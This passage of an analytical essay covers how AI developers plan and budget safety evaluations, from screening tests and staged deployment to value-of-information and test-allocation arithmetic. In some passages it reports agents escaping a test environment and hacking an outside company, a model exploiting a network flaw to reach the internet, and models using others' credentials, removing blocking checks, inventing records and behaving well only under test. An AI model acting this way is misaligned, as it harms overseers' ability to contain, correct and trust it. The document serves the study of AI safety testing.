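Here that is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. Readers need this combined figure, but a developer that reports only the 90 percent is describing just its deep test. Even a perfect deep test would raise the total only to 80 percent, because the two models that the screen cleared never undergo it.

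The developer would gain more by lowering the score at which the screen flags a model. Suppose the screen then flags 95 percent of the dangerous models and 40 percent of the others. About 46 models go on to the deep test, the cost rises to roughly $960,000, and the process finds 8.6 of the 10 dangerous models.

The value of *d* depends on whether the two tests miss the same models. If run on all 100 models, the deep test would miss one dangerous model. The two-step process finds 8 dangerous models if the screen also misses that one, and 7 if it is among the 8 that the screen flags. Screening therefore does the most harm when the screen cannot detect something that the deep test would catch. This is likely for hacking tests with a low token limit, since AISI found that agents complete some tasks only with a much larger token budget.

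A planner also needs to know *s*, but can't learn it if only flagged models get a deep test, because nobody will find out how many dangerous models the screen cleared. OpenAI says it will use periodic deep dives to validate its automated tests, and some of these should be on models with low scores. But a few such checks provide little evidence. In the example, giving the deep test to 10 of the 74 cleared models would cost $200,000 and have only a 23 percent chance of finding at least one of the two dangerous ones.

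### Which models a developer may excuse

Developers release many models that differ only slightly from earlier ones, and repeating every test on each would take effort away from substantially new models, which need it more. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has a rule for these slightly changed models. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and names four risks that developers must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

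For each risk, a developer can argue that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, normally one that has been through the full assessment and whose risks the developer found acceptable. To make this argument, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin.

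If the argument succeeds, the developer need not bring in independent outside evaluators for that risk. It still has to test the model, because the comparison depends on benchmark scores. The exemption is therefore another screening test and has the same weakness, since a model that matches its predecessor on short questions may be much better at long tasks. Small differences can also add up: if outsiders examine one model and each of its next five successors is 2 points better than the one before, the fifth is 10 points better than the model they examined. A careful developer would compare every successor with the model that outsiders examined.

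The code's second exception to outside evaluation covers developers that made a genuine early search and found nobody qualified. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, this exception could matter more than the first. A developer that starts looking two weeks before release should not be able to rely on it.

The code also requires developers to give their evaluation teams suitable expertise, enough time and computing power, adequate access to the model and engineering support. Few rules address the quality of testing so directly. A developer that runs all the right tests but with too few tokens, or with no time to fix a broken scaffold, would not meet this requirement. But what counts as "adequate" is a matter of judgement, and a regulator would have to know what resources a good test of each risk needs before it could conclude that a developer had provided too little.

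OpenAI has its own exemption for smaller or specialised versions of a model that it has judged to be below High. It will not ordinarily take extra safety measures for such a version unless it has reason to believe that the version is significantly more capable. Fortune reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models, which are finished models trained further on chosen material.

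OpenAI's rule is sensible for a version that is just smaller and cheaper to run. It is weaker for fine-tuning, which can add abilities, because testing is the most obvious way to find reason to believe that a model has become more capable. Running the quick screen on every version and applying the exemption only to the deep tests would solve most of this problem with little extra effort.

### When to test

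Most of these rules schedule testing before a model's release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks. Cars and toys mostly endanger their customers, so testing them before release makes sense, but a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Someone may steal it, an employee may secretly misuse it, or the model may pursue its own goals by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers.

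These dangers begin at different times. Misuse by staff becomes possible once the model is in internal use, and a misaligned model might cause trouble even during training. Theft becomes possible as soon as the trained model exists, and the developer can't remove that risk by switching the model off. METR therefore asks developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and at least to test for dangerous abilities before staff use it widely. It still considers testing before release necessary to prevent misuse by customers.

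The drawback of early testing is that the model keeps changing. A test halfway through training can show that the model is already dangerous, but it can't show that the finished model will be safe. A developer that moves its one big test from the end to the middle would know less about the model it releases. To follow METR's argument, a developer would have to test more in total, or run cheap tests early and save expensive ones for when the model gains new access.

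OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports METR's view that internal use can be dangerous. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. People found these failures by giving the model real work and watching what it did. The company paused access to the model and used the failures to build new tests. Running the existing tests earlier would not have helped, because they could not detect the problem.

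That July, OpenAI's agents also escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the incident and early evidence about Astra as signs that the risks of capable AI were growing. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out three stages, with a safety review before a model can advance between them.

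In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in closed environments with no live internet access. It does not yet trust the model's alignment, so it depends mainly on containment and monitoring. Much of the testing therefore checks whether the containment holds. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

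During internal deployment, staff use the model for practical work. Employees can give it wider access to the internet and to the company's messaging system, code and infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the November post. Containment offers less protection here, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, limits built into the surrounding system and live monitoring. It watches especially for models that get round restrictions or send sensitive data where they shouldn't.

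External deployment makes the model available to more people and organisations. By then OpenAI should have evidence from the first two stages, but its customers will set tasks that its researchers never did. Customers may also misuse the model on purpose, so tests of refusals and filters matter most at this stage.

Under the staged system, a team has to pass a review before each new stage, so it can't spend its whole budget on a final round of capability tests. It has to know early on whether its containment works, because a mistake there can halt development. IT之家 reports that on 20 September a model in training used a flaw in the network set-up to get limited internet access, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Monitoring also requires extra computing, which Constantin puts at about 20 percent.

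OpenAI concedes that its new requirements slow down releases, and it reviews its own work. According to the November post, OpenAI may take its decisions to the Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But a developer under pressure could still pass a model through all three stages on thin evidence, so the value of the reviews depends on what evidence OpenAI requires at each one.

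### Starting from claims

OpenAI has introduced safety cases as part of this process. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It begins with a broad claim, such as that staff can safely use a new model on the company's code. The writers break this into narrower claims until each is small enough to check. A planner then chooses tests to supply the evidence these claims need.

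OpenAI's 2025 framework already contained the materials for this. It gave examples of claims about safeguards and of the evidence that might support each one:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Users cannot get dangerous help from the model | Experts and automated attackers try to break its refusals and record how much effort each success takes |
| Monitors stop misuse in time | Testers measure how much misuse the monitors detect, and how quickly staff fix a known jailbreak |
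| The people with access will not misuse it | The developer widens access gradually and watches for abuse |
| The model cannot get past its restrictions | Testers see whether it can break weaker versions of the same security controls |

Only the last of these measures an ability of the model, and its purpose is to check the security controls. OpenAI used to check its safeguards by rerunning its capability tests on the protected model, but it now calls that approach flawed. A low score might show only that the model refuses those particular questions.

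A team that works from claims can drop any test that supports none of them, however well established the test is. It can also see which claims have no test behind them, which a list of completed tests would not show.

The structure of the argument also shows where more testing would help. OpenAI requires its safeguards to cover every plausible known route to severe harm, but a single well-supported claim may be enough for any one route. Suppose there are four routes, and the evidence leaves a 5 percent chance that each is open. If the chances are independent, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one is open. Halving the chance on a single route lowers the total only to about 16 percent, so the team has to work on all four.

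If two protections on the same route each have a 20 percent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 4 percent when the failures are independent, but it can be as high as 20 percent when one trick defeats both. In that case, a test that tries to defeat them together is worth more than further tests of each alone.

A current assessment shows how claims can depend on one another. A team of six from Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deception by AI models, is spending four months inside OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers, that strong tests do not draw out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

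The last claim supports the two before it. Finding no attempts during internal use is weak evidence if an attempt would have gone unnoticed, and so is a test in which the model appeared to behave well. A team with time for only one thorough investigation should probably start with detectability.

Safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power, where engineers understand the systems far better than anyone understands a large AI model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" in September and acknowledged that new abilities make the same rigour hard to achieve. If the people writing a safety case overlook a route to harm, the argument can also look complete and every test can succeed while that route stays open.

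### Dangers that nobody has listed

A common objection to all of these methods is that they direct effort to dangers people have already identified. A test team with a list of three dangers will become very good at testing for those three, and a fourth will get whatever time is left. OpenAI's condition that a danger be measurable makes this worse, because people have to study a danger before they can measure it. The failures OpenAI found in its long-running model show that the problem is real.

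Lists also go out of date. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that each generation of models is better at detecting artificial details, so a test that seemed realistic to one model may be obviously artificial to the next. If a team repeats the same tests every year, the results can look the same even as the tests become less informative.

But a developer with no list could choose its tests separately for each model and leave out any it expected to go badly, and outsiders would have nothing to compare the choice with. The removal of persuasion drew criticism because persuasion had been on a public list. A developer that had never listed it could have stopped testing for it without anyone noticing. Fixed tests also let a team see whether a new model is worse than the last one in some respect.

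It is better to keep the list and set aside some effort to look for risks outside it. The EU's code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and abilities, alongside tests of the named risks. OpenAI gives "auditor agents" a large amount of computing power to look for ways a model might misbehave. These agents can change a task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt.

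OpenAI reports catching models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. When a finding reveals a gap in its tests, OpenAI confirms the finding and adds a fixed test for it to its list, so that it isn't forgotten.

OpenAI's framework does not specify how much effort should go into searching. Reserving a fixed share for it would be easier to defend than using whatever remains after the required tests, which may be nothing in a four-day assessment. The auditor agents look for misconduct by a model during a task, so they are unlikely to detect harm that builds up over millions of ordinary conversations, as manipulation might.

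## Calculating what a test is worth

A list of dangers helps a team decide what to test for, but not whether a particular test is worth its cost. Since the 1960s, statisticians have been able to judge this by calculating the value of information, which is how much a test reduces the expected loss from a decision by allowing a better choice. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the method in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard argued that the importance of an uncertainty depends on what is at stake as well as on the probabilities.

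A test has value only if at least one of its possible results would change what someone does. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) prove a version of this for companies that monitor AI agents already in use: a finding is worth nothing exactly when the best repair is the same whatever the finding. They studied an agent that conducts job interviews by video. Reviewers scored a new batch of its interviews roughly every fortnight for five months, but the company updated the live version only three times. Zhang and Esposito take this as a sign that the company was short of repairs, not information, though bundling changes into a few large updates would produce the same pattern. If they are right, another batch of reviews would have been worth little.

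The decision can be about something other than release. *From More to Better* (2026) gives the example of a debugging test that helps developers fix a weakness in a coding agent, even if the weakness is too minor to delay the launch. But a planner does have to name a decision that will still be open when the result arrives.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its new model has a dangerous capability. If it does, releasing the model without safeguards will cause harm that costs 1,000. Safeguards cost 60 and prevent the harm completely. The units could be thousands or millions of dollars.

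Without a test, the developer can release the model unprotected, at an expected cost of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, or add safeguards for 60. Safeguards are the better choice, so the expected cost is 60.

With a perfect test, the developer would pay 60 for safeguards in the 10 percent of cases where the test finds the capability, and nothing in the other 90 percent. The expected cost would fall from 60 to 0.1 × 60 = 6, so a perfect test is worth 60 − 6 = 54, which is the most any test of this capability can be worth for this decision.

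Now take a test that catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Model is dangerous | Model is safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags it | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Test clears it | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.83 |

A flagged model has a 0.08 / 0.17 = 47 percent chance of being dangerous. Releasing it unprotected would cost 471 on average, so the developer pays 60 for safeguards. A cleared model has a 0.02 / 0.83 = 2.4 percent chance of being dangerous. Releasing it unprotected costs 24 on average, which is less than 60, so the developer goes ahead. The expected cost with the test is

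0.17 × 60 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 10.2 + 20 = 30.2,

and the test is worth 60 − 30.2 = 29.8. If it costs more than that, counting any delay to the release, the developer should skip it and just add the safeguards.

Here the test raises expected harm from zero to 20, because without it the developer would have protected every model. The developer still benefits overall, but only because it spends 49.8 less on safeguards. A test reduces harm when the developer would otherwise have released the model unprotected, so judging a test plan requires knowing what the developer would have done without the test.

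For other numbers, let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *H* the harm, *C* the cost of safeguards, *s* the share of dangerous models that the test catches and *f* the share of safe models that it wrongly flags. A developer that follows the test's result has an expected cost of

*C*[*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*] + *Hp*(1 − *s*).

The test's value is the smaller of *pH* and *C*, minus this amount, or zero if the answer is negative.

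### When the value falls to zero

The two choices cost the same when the chance of danger is 60 / 1,000, or 6 percent. The test matters only if its result can move the developer from one side of that line to the other. Keeping everything else the same and changing the initial probability gives:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Best choice without a test (expected cost) | Value of a perfect test | Value of the imperfect test |
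|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Release unprotected (5) | 4.7 | 0 |
| 2% | Release unprotected (20) | 18.8 | 9.2 |
| 6% | Either (60) | 56.4 | 39.5 |
| 10% | Add safeguards (60) | 54 | 29.8 |
| 20% | Add safeguards (60) | 48 | 5.6 |
| 30% | Add safeguards (60) | 42 | 0 |

If a model has a 0.5 percent chance of being dangerous before testing, a flag raises that chance to only 3.9 percent, so the developer would still release it without safeguards. If the initial chance is 30 percent, a clear result lowers it to only 8.7 percent, so the developer would still add safeguards. The imperfect test is worth something only when the initial chance is between about 0.8 and 22 percent. It is worth most at 6 percent, where a developer without the test would have no reason to prefer either choice.

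A test's value also depends on its accuracy. If the chance of danger is 10 percent, a test that catches fewer than about 48 percent of dangerous models is worth nothing, because the developer could not trust it enough to leave the safeguards off. Above that level, each extra percentage point of dangerous models caught adds 0.94 to the test's value. Each extra percentage point of false alarms subtracts only 0.54, and the test keeps some value until it flags about 65 percent of safe models. Better elicitation is therefore a good use of money here, and a poorly elicited test may be worth nothing.

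The share of dangerous models that a test catches also depends on how dangerous they are. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this by ranking tests by the level of danger each can detect and giving every level a sensitivity *r*. If *r* is the same at every level, the chance of detecting that a model has passed a threshold is 1 − e^(−*rd*), where *d* is how far past the threshold the model is. When *r* is 1, this is 39 percent for a model half a level past the threshold and 86 percent for one two levels past it. In the worked example, 39 percent is too low for the tests to be worth anything. The paper doesn't model the harm itself, so its equations can be used to calculate *s* but not the value of a test.

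A test is worth less when the model recognises it and behaves well only until it is over. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a test can end up revealing nothing about how the model will behave in use.

Values don't add up across tests. Suppose a test catches 45 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. It is worth nothing alone. But if the team runs two such tests that err independently, and counts a flag from either, it will catch about 70 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 19 percent of safe ones. The two tests together are worth 15.3, though a planner who judged each separately would drop both.

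The same arithmetic can show whether a cheap screen saves enough money to justify the dangerous models it misses. In the earlier screening example, where 10 percent of models were dangerous, as here, the deep test alone caught 90 percent of them for $20,000 per model, and screening first caught 72 percent for $5,700. Neither approach led to false alarms in the end. With the harm and safeguard costs used here, the deep test is worth 44.6 units per model and the two-step process 27.7. The difference of 16.9 units outweighs the $14,300 saved if a unit is worth more than about $850, which corresponds to a harm of about $850,000. The dangers on developers' lists are far larger than that, so a team should screen first only if it lacks experts or time.

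### Where the numbers come from

The 10 percent and the 1,000 are guesses. Several groups have tried to replace such guesses with estimates for real risks.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the harm that would follow if an AI model got a particular test result. In his scenario, AI enables an extra 10 percent of people with science or engineering degrees to make an influenza virus in a randomised trial, and experts judge that it also helps produce satisfactory attack plans. He multiplies estimates such as the number of people with the skills, the share who would try, and the deaths if an epidemic took hold. He estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent without further safeguards. This would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he values at roughly $100 billion.

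Righetti's 90 percent range for expected deaths in that scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the work and gave similar but somewhat lower estimates. They were responding to his model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than separate estimates would have been. A planner could use his figure for *H* but would still need to estimate the chance that a particular model meets the conditions.

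The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. The predicted fivefold rise in risk is harder to check than the timing, but Active Site's laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt it.

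The survey also casts doubt on the assumption that safeguards prevent all the harm. In a scenario where AI lets half of non-experts make influenza, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent, falling to 0.4 percent with protection against jailbreaks and a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders. Together, the two measures remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk from AI. Using nine-tenths in the worked example changes the test's value only from 29.8 to 31.8. But a developer cannot require DNA suppliers to screen orders, so its own safeguards would probably achieve less.

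Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of hacking risk in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model splits the risk from one kind of attack into the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage. Estimators then judged how each number would change as AI solved harder benchmark tasks. Nine human experts each made 50 estimates for one model, which covers ransomware attacks against smaller companies. Simulated experts run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates for the other eight.

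The two kinds of estimator sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten on how much AI raised the total ransomware risk. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but they hope that published numbers will help experts pinpoint their disagreements. They also found that no single factor explained most of the uncertainty about total risk. Even a perfect test of whether AI makes attacks more likely to succeed would therefore leave much of that uncertainty.

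A planner can still use rough numbers by checking how wrong they would have to be to change the plan. Suppose one expert puts the chance of danger in the worked example at 3 percent and another puts it at 15 percent. Without the test, the first would release the model unprotected and the second would add safeguards, but they value the test similarly, at 16.7 and 17.7. If it costs 10, both should want to run it.

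Zhang and Esposito do a similar calculation for the interview agent. Its reviewers cost $7,806 a month, and by September the company received 428 fewer interview-related support requests a month than it would have at May's rate. If each request costs $100 to handle, the reviews pay for themselves if they caused at least 18 percent of that reduction. Nobody knows what share they caused, but engineers who know what was repaired and why can judge whether 18 percent is plausible.

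Another approach avoids these guesses. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, calculate an upper bound on the chance of seeing a kind of failure that has not yet appeared. Developers can check the bound as often as they like and stop testing once it falls below a chosen limit. This is useful for open-ended testing, where nobody can list the dangers in advance. But the bound doesn't measure how much damage a new failure would do, so choosing the limit still takes a judgement about harm.

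### Extreme losses

When the possible harm is enormous, almost any test seems worth its price. A $1.9 million trial like Active Site's would pay for itself if it had a 1 in 50,000 chance of leading a developer to prevent one year of the harm Righetti puts at $100 billion, ignoring the cost of the safeguards. Nearly every serious biology test would pass this check, so a team with a limited budget can't use it to choose which ones to run.

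Extreme harm can also make a test worthless. If the harm in the worked example is 3,000 instead of 1,000, releasing a cleared model without safeguards causes an average harm of 72. Safeguards cost 60, so the developer would add them whatever the result, and the test has no value. To be worth anything, the test would have to catch more than about 83 percent of dangerous models. If the harm is 100,000, it would have to catch more than 99.5 percent, and no evaluator can show that a test does this. For the worst dangers, a developer that can afford safeguards should add them without waiting for proof that the model is dangerous, and use its testing effort to check whether the safeguards work.

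The size of the harm is also the hardest number to estimate, because it is an average that a few very bad outcomes can dominate. Among the human experts on ransomware, the average estimate of total risk was above the 75th percentile of the distribution. Suppose the 1,000 in the example represents a 1 percent chance of losing 100,000 and a 99 percent chance of losing nothing. The test has no value to someone who thinks the chance of that loss is 0.1 percent, because they will put the harm at 100 and release even a flagged model. It also has no value to someone who thinks the chance is 3 percent, because they will put the harm at 3,000 and protect even a cleared model.

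In this example, the test has value if the harm is between about 128 and 2,490, roughly a 20-fold range. The top of Righetti's range for expected deaths is about 250 times the bottom. A planner facing that much uncertainty should calculate the test's value at several levels of harm, since a single figure would not show that the value may be zero when harm is low or high.

### Later models and other developers

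The calculation so far covers one decision about one model. If the result also settled the same decision for a second, nearly identical model, the test would be worth twice as much. But results go out of date. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without reviews, the company could no longer tell whether its interview agent had changed as much as it did around its largest measured update. The estimate is loose, ranging from 1 to 21 weeks. Much of the change they measured happened between updates, so a company that retests only after an update could miss it.

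Old results also help to predict new ones, which makes some new tests less valuable. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports how closely a new model's benchmark scores can be predicted from older models' results and a few of its own scores. For GPT-4.5, the median error was 6.0 points with one known score and 1.3 points with ten. If a team can predict a result that closely, running the test will rarely change its plans. Skipping a test is riskier for dangerous capabilities, because the results that matter most are the ones that differ from what earlier results would predict.

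A published result can also help other developers, by showing them a danger to look for or a test that works. A developer valuing a test has little reason to count that benefit, and it may count only the harm it would suffer itself. The test could even have negative value to the developer if the law penalises it for knowing about a danger. A government institute can count the benefits to everyone, so it may have reason to pay for a test that no single developer would pay for.

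## Dividing a fixed budget among risks and levels of danger

A team that knows which tests are worth running still has to decide how much to run each one. That depends on how quickly extra runs stop being useful. For many safety tests, this depends mainly on how rare the failure is.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a model gives dangerous help once in every 1,000 requests. The chance of catching this failure at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, with *p* = 0.001, the same formula used for repeated attempts at a hacking task. The chance is about 10 percent for 100 runs and 63 percent for 1,000, and it takes 2,995 runs to reach 95 percent. Those 2,995 runs would cost about $60 at two cents per question, or about $120,000 at $40 per attempt, the price in the invented hacking example.

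A team that has seen no failures can use the same formula backwards. It looks for the failure rate that would produce *n* clean runs only 5 percent of the time, which means solving

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The team can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advised surgeons to keep this rule in mind whenever a report lists no complications. They gave the rule for samples of more than 30.

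Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to AI safety tests. AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model answers none of them harmfully, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57 percent, or about one in 174. But a model that fails once in 1,000 requests would answer all 520 without a failure 59 percent of the time. The largest of the eight sets Kaur checked has 2,100 prompts, and the same model would still pass it 12 percent of the time. Kaur concludes that current sets are large enough to detect failures that happen about once in 100 requests, but far too small to detect rare, catastrophic ones.

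Those figures assume independent runs, but prompts written from the same template are not independent. If the 520 prompts came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kaur's correction would divide their number by 1.9, leaving the equivalent of about 274 independent prompts. The bound would then rise to roughly 1.1 percent. Similarly, an expert who sends a model 100 messages, each building on the last reply, has made only one attempt.

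A team can also apply the rule to part of its data, with *n* as the size of that part. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains this for age and gender groups in drug trials. If a team divides 3,000 clean runs equally among ten languages, its bound is 0.1 percent overall but 1 percent for any one language. The bounds also weaken when a team watches for many kinds of failure at once, a problem that *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) addresses. With 20 kinds of failure, a simple correction raises each bound from 3/*n* to about 6/*n* so that the team can be 95 percent confident in all of them together.

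Even a low upper bound on a model's failure rate allows many failures once the model is in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a million, but that failure would happen about 1,000 times in every billion queries.

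Their remedy is to get more information from each query. They estimate the probability that a query would lead to a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did, then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Such forecasts are useful for deciding where to look harder, but a factor of ten is a wide margin. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of query as the testers did, and the experiments used Claude models from 2024.

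Extra runs are more useful on some prompts than on others. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts five times each on a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B. No failures appeared for 4,923 of the prompts, but 790 of these failed at least once in a further 150 runs of each prompt. The overall share of unsafe answers rose only from 7.50 to 7.54 percent, so five runs were enough to estimate the average but not to show which prompts could fail. Some of the 790 may be marking errors, because a prompt counted as failing if just one of its 150 answers was marked unsafe, and the automated marker agreed with a human on only 80 percent of a sample of answers.

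Broadwater and Broadwater then used the first five runs to predict which of the prompts that looked clean would fail later. The top tenth of their ranking contained 25 percent of the hidden failures, compared with the 10 percent expected in a random tenth. Picking the prompts that most resembled earlier failures did nearly as well, so a team can target its additional runs without building a complicated model.

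### Making the last run equally useful on every risk

Now suppose a team has to divide a fixed number of runs among several risks. Give each risk a weight *w*, the harm that the team would expect from it without any testing. This is the chance that the fault exists multiplied by the harm if nobody finds it. Let *p* be the chance that one run exposes the fault if it exists, and assume that the team fixes whatever it finds. After *n* runs, the residual risk, meaning the expected harm from dangers that the tests would miss, is

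*w*(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

One more run lowers this by *wp*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. Each run therefore removes slightly less expected harm than the one before it.

The team should move its last run on one risk to another risk whenever the run would remove more expected harm there. When no such move is left, the last run on each tested risk removes the same expected harm, and a first run on any untested risk would remove no more. If some runs need more money or expert time than others, the team should compare the harm removed per dollar, or per hour of expert time if that will run out first.

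For example, a team might have 6,000 runs to divide among three risks with weights of 100, 10 and 1. Each run has a probability *p* = 0.001 of exposing the fault it tests for, if that fault is present. Because *p* is so small, the chance of missing a fault that is present in all *n* runs, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is almost equal to e^(−*pn*), which simplifies the calculation.

| Weight of the risk | Runs in the best split | Harm left | Runs in equal shares | Harm left |
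|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,151 | 1.575 | 2,000 | 13.53 |
| 10 | 1,849 | 1.574 | 2,000 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.14 |
| Total | 6,000 | 4.15 | 6,000 | 15.02 |

The first risk starts ten times as large as the second. Reducing it by a factor of ten takes ln 10 / 0.001, or about 2,303 runs, so the first risk needs that many more runs than the second before the two are equal. Dividing the remaining 3,697 runs equally between them gives the split in the table. The third risk gets no runs because its first run would remove 0.001 units of harm, while the last run on each of the others removes about 0.0016. It would get its first run only if the team had more than about 6,900 runs in total.

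A tenfold difference in weight leads to only about 2.2 times as many runs. Dividing the runs in proportion to the weights would give the first risk 5,405 runs and leave a higher total harm, 7.2, because too many runs would go to the first risk after most of its danger had been removed.

The split also depends on how easily a run exposes each fault. Suppose each run has a 0.0001 chance of exposing the fault behind the heaviest risk, instead of 0.001. The rule then gives that risk about 5,455 of the 6,000 runs, and the total harm left is still about 65. Making that test as sensitive as the others would bring the total back to 4.15, which no reallocation of runs could do. If the chance were 0.00001, all 6,000 runs would remove less than 6 percent of the risk, and the team would do better to rely on safeguards or find another kind of evidence.

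Kaur gives an example of how much testing a better method can save. In it, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, so one unsuccessful campaign lowers the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If a dangerous model failed once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one half as often, a model would have to pass about 4,400 fixed prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence. These rates are invented, but a team can estimate how often its own tests succeed against dangerous models by trying them on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur finds that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them.

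A team that has no estimate of a risk's failure rate should make a best estimate and keep the 3/*n* bound for reporting what the tests have ruled out. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using cautious figures as estimates can lead to poor decisions later. Suppose one risk has had 30 clean runs and another 3,000. Their bounds are 10 percent and 0.1 percent, so a planner who used them as failure rates would treat the first risk as 100 times more likely, when the only known difference is the amount of testing. Combining several bounds compounds their pessimism, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* explains.

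A team can also revise its split as results come in. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested this on records of 824 runs in which an agent built on GPT-4o handled 70 airline customer-service scenarios. They gave each scenario an impact score, from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an irreversible action. Their method chooses the next scenario by multiplying this score by an estimate of how likely the agent is to fail, which it updates after every run. The estimate is partly random, so that scenarios with little evidence still get tried.

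With 50 runs, the method found 86 percent of the impact-weighted failures that a planner with perfect foresight could have found. Dividing the runs equally among scenarios found 25 percent. About a third of the scenarios never failed, and equal division used a third of the runs on them. The method's advantage shrank as the budget grew. At 700 runs, the method found 99.7 percent and equal division found 81 percent.

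This experiment is good evidence for adjusting a small budget as results arrive, but it exaggerates how much doing so helps to find new dangers. The score counts a failure every time it recurs, so the method scores higher by returning to a scenario already known to be faulty. A developer deciding whether to release a model usually learns most from the first failure. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures need not mean finding more kinds of failure. The experiment also covers only one agent in one setting, where the faults stayed the same whatever the testers did. In a real audit, a company that knows what the auditor will check may change its behaviour in response.

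### Why every risk should get some runs

The best split in the example depends on accurate weights. If the third risk's true weight is 50, the planned split, which never tests that risk, leaves a total harm of 53, while equal shares leave 22. A planner who knew the true weights would have used about 2,998, 696 and 2,305 runs on the three risks and left a total harm of 15.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn of the same problem with their impact scores. If the score for a serious scenario is too low, the method may rarely run it and so never collect the failures that would correct its estimate. They also warn against treating a scenario as safe just because the method seldom chose it.

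A minimum number of runs for every risk is a form of insurance against such mistakes. In the example, suppose the team reserves 1,000 runs for the third risk and divides the other 5,000 between the first two in the best way:

| Split | Harm left if the third weight is 1 | Harm left if it is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Best split for the stated weights | 4.1 | 53.1 |
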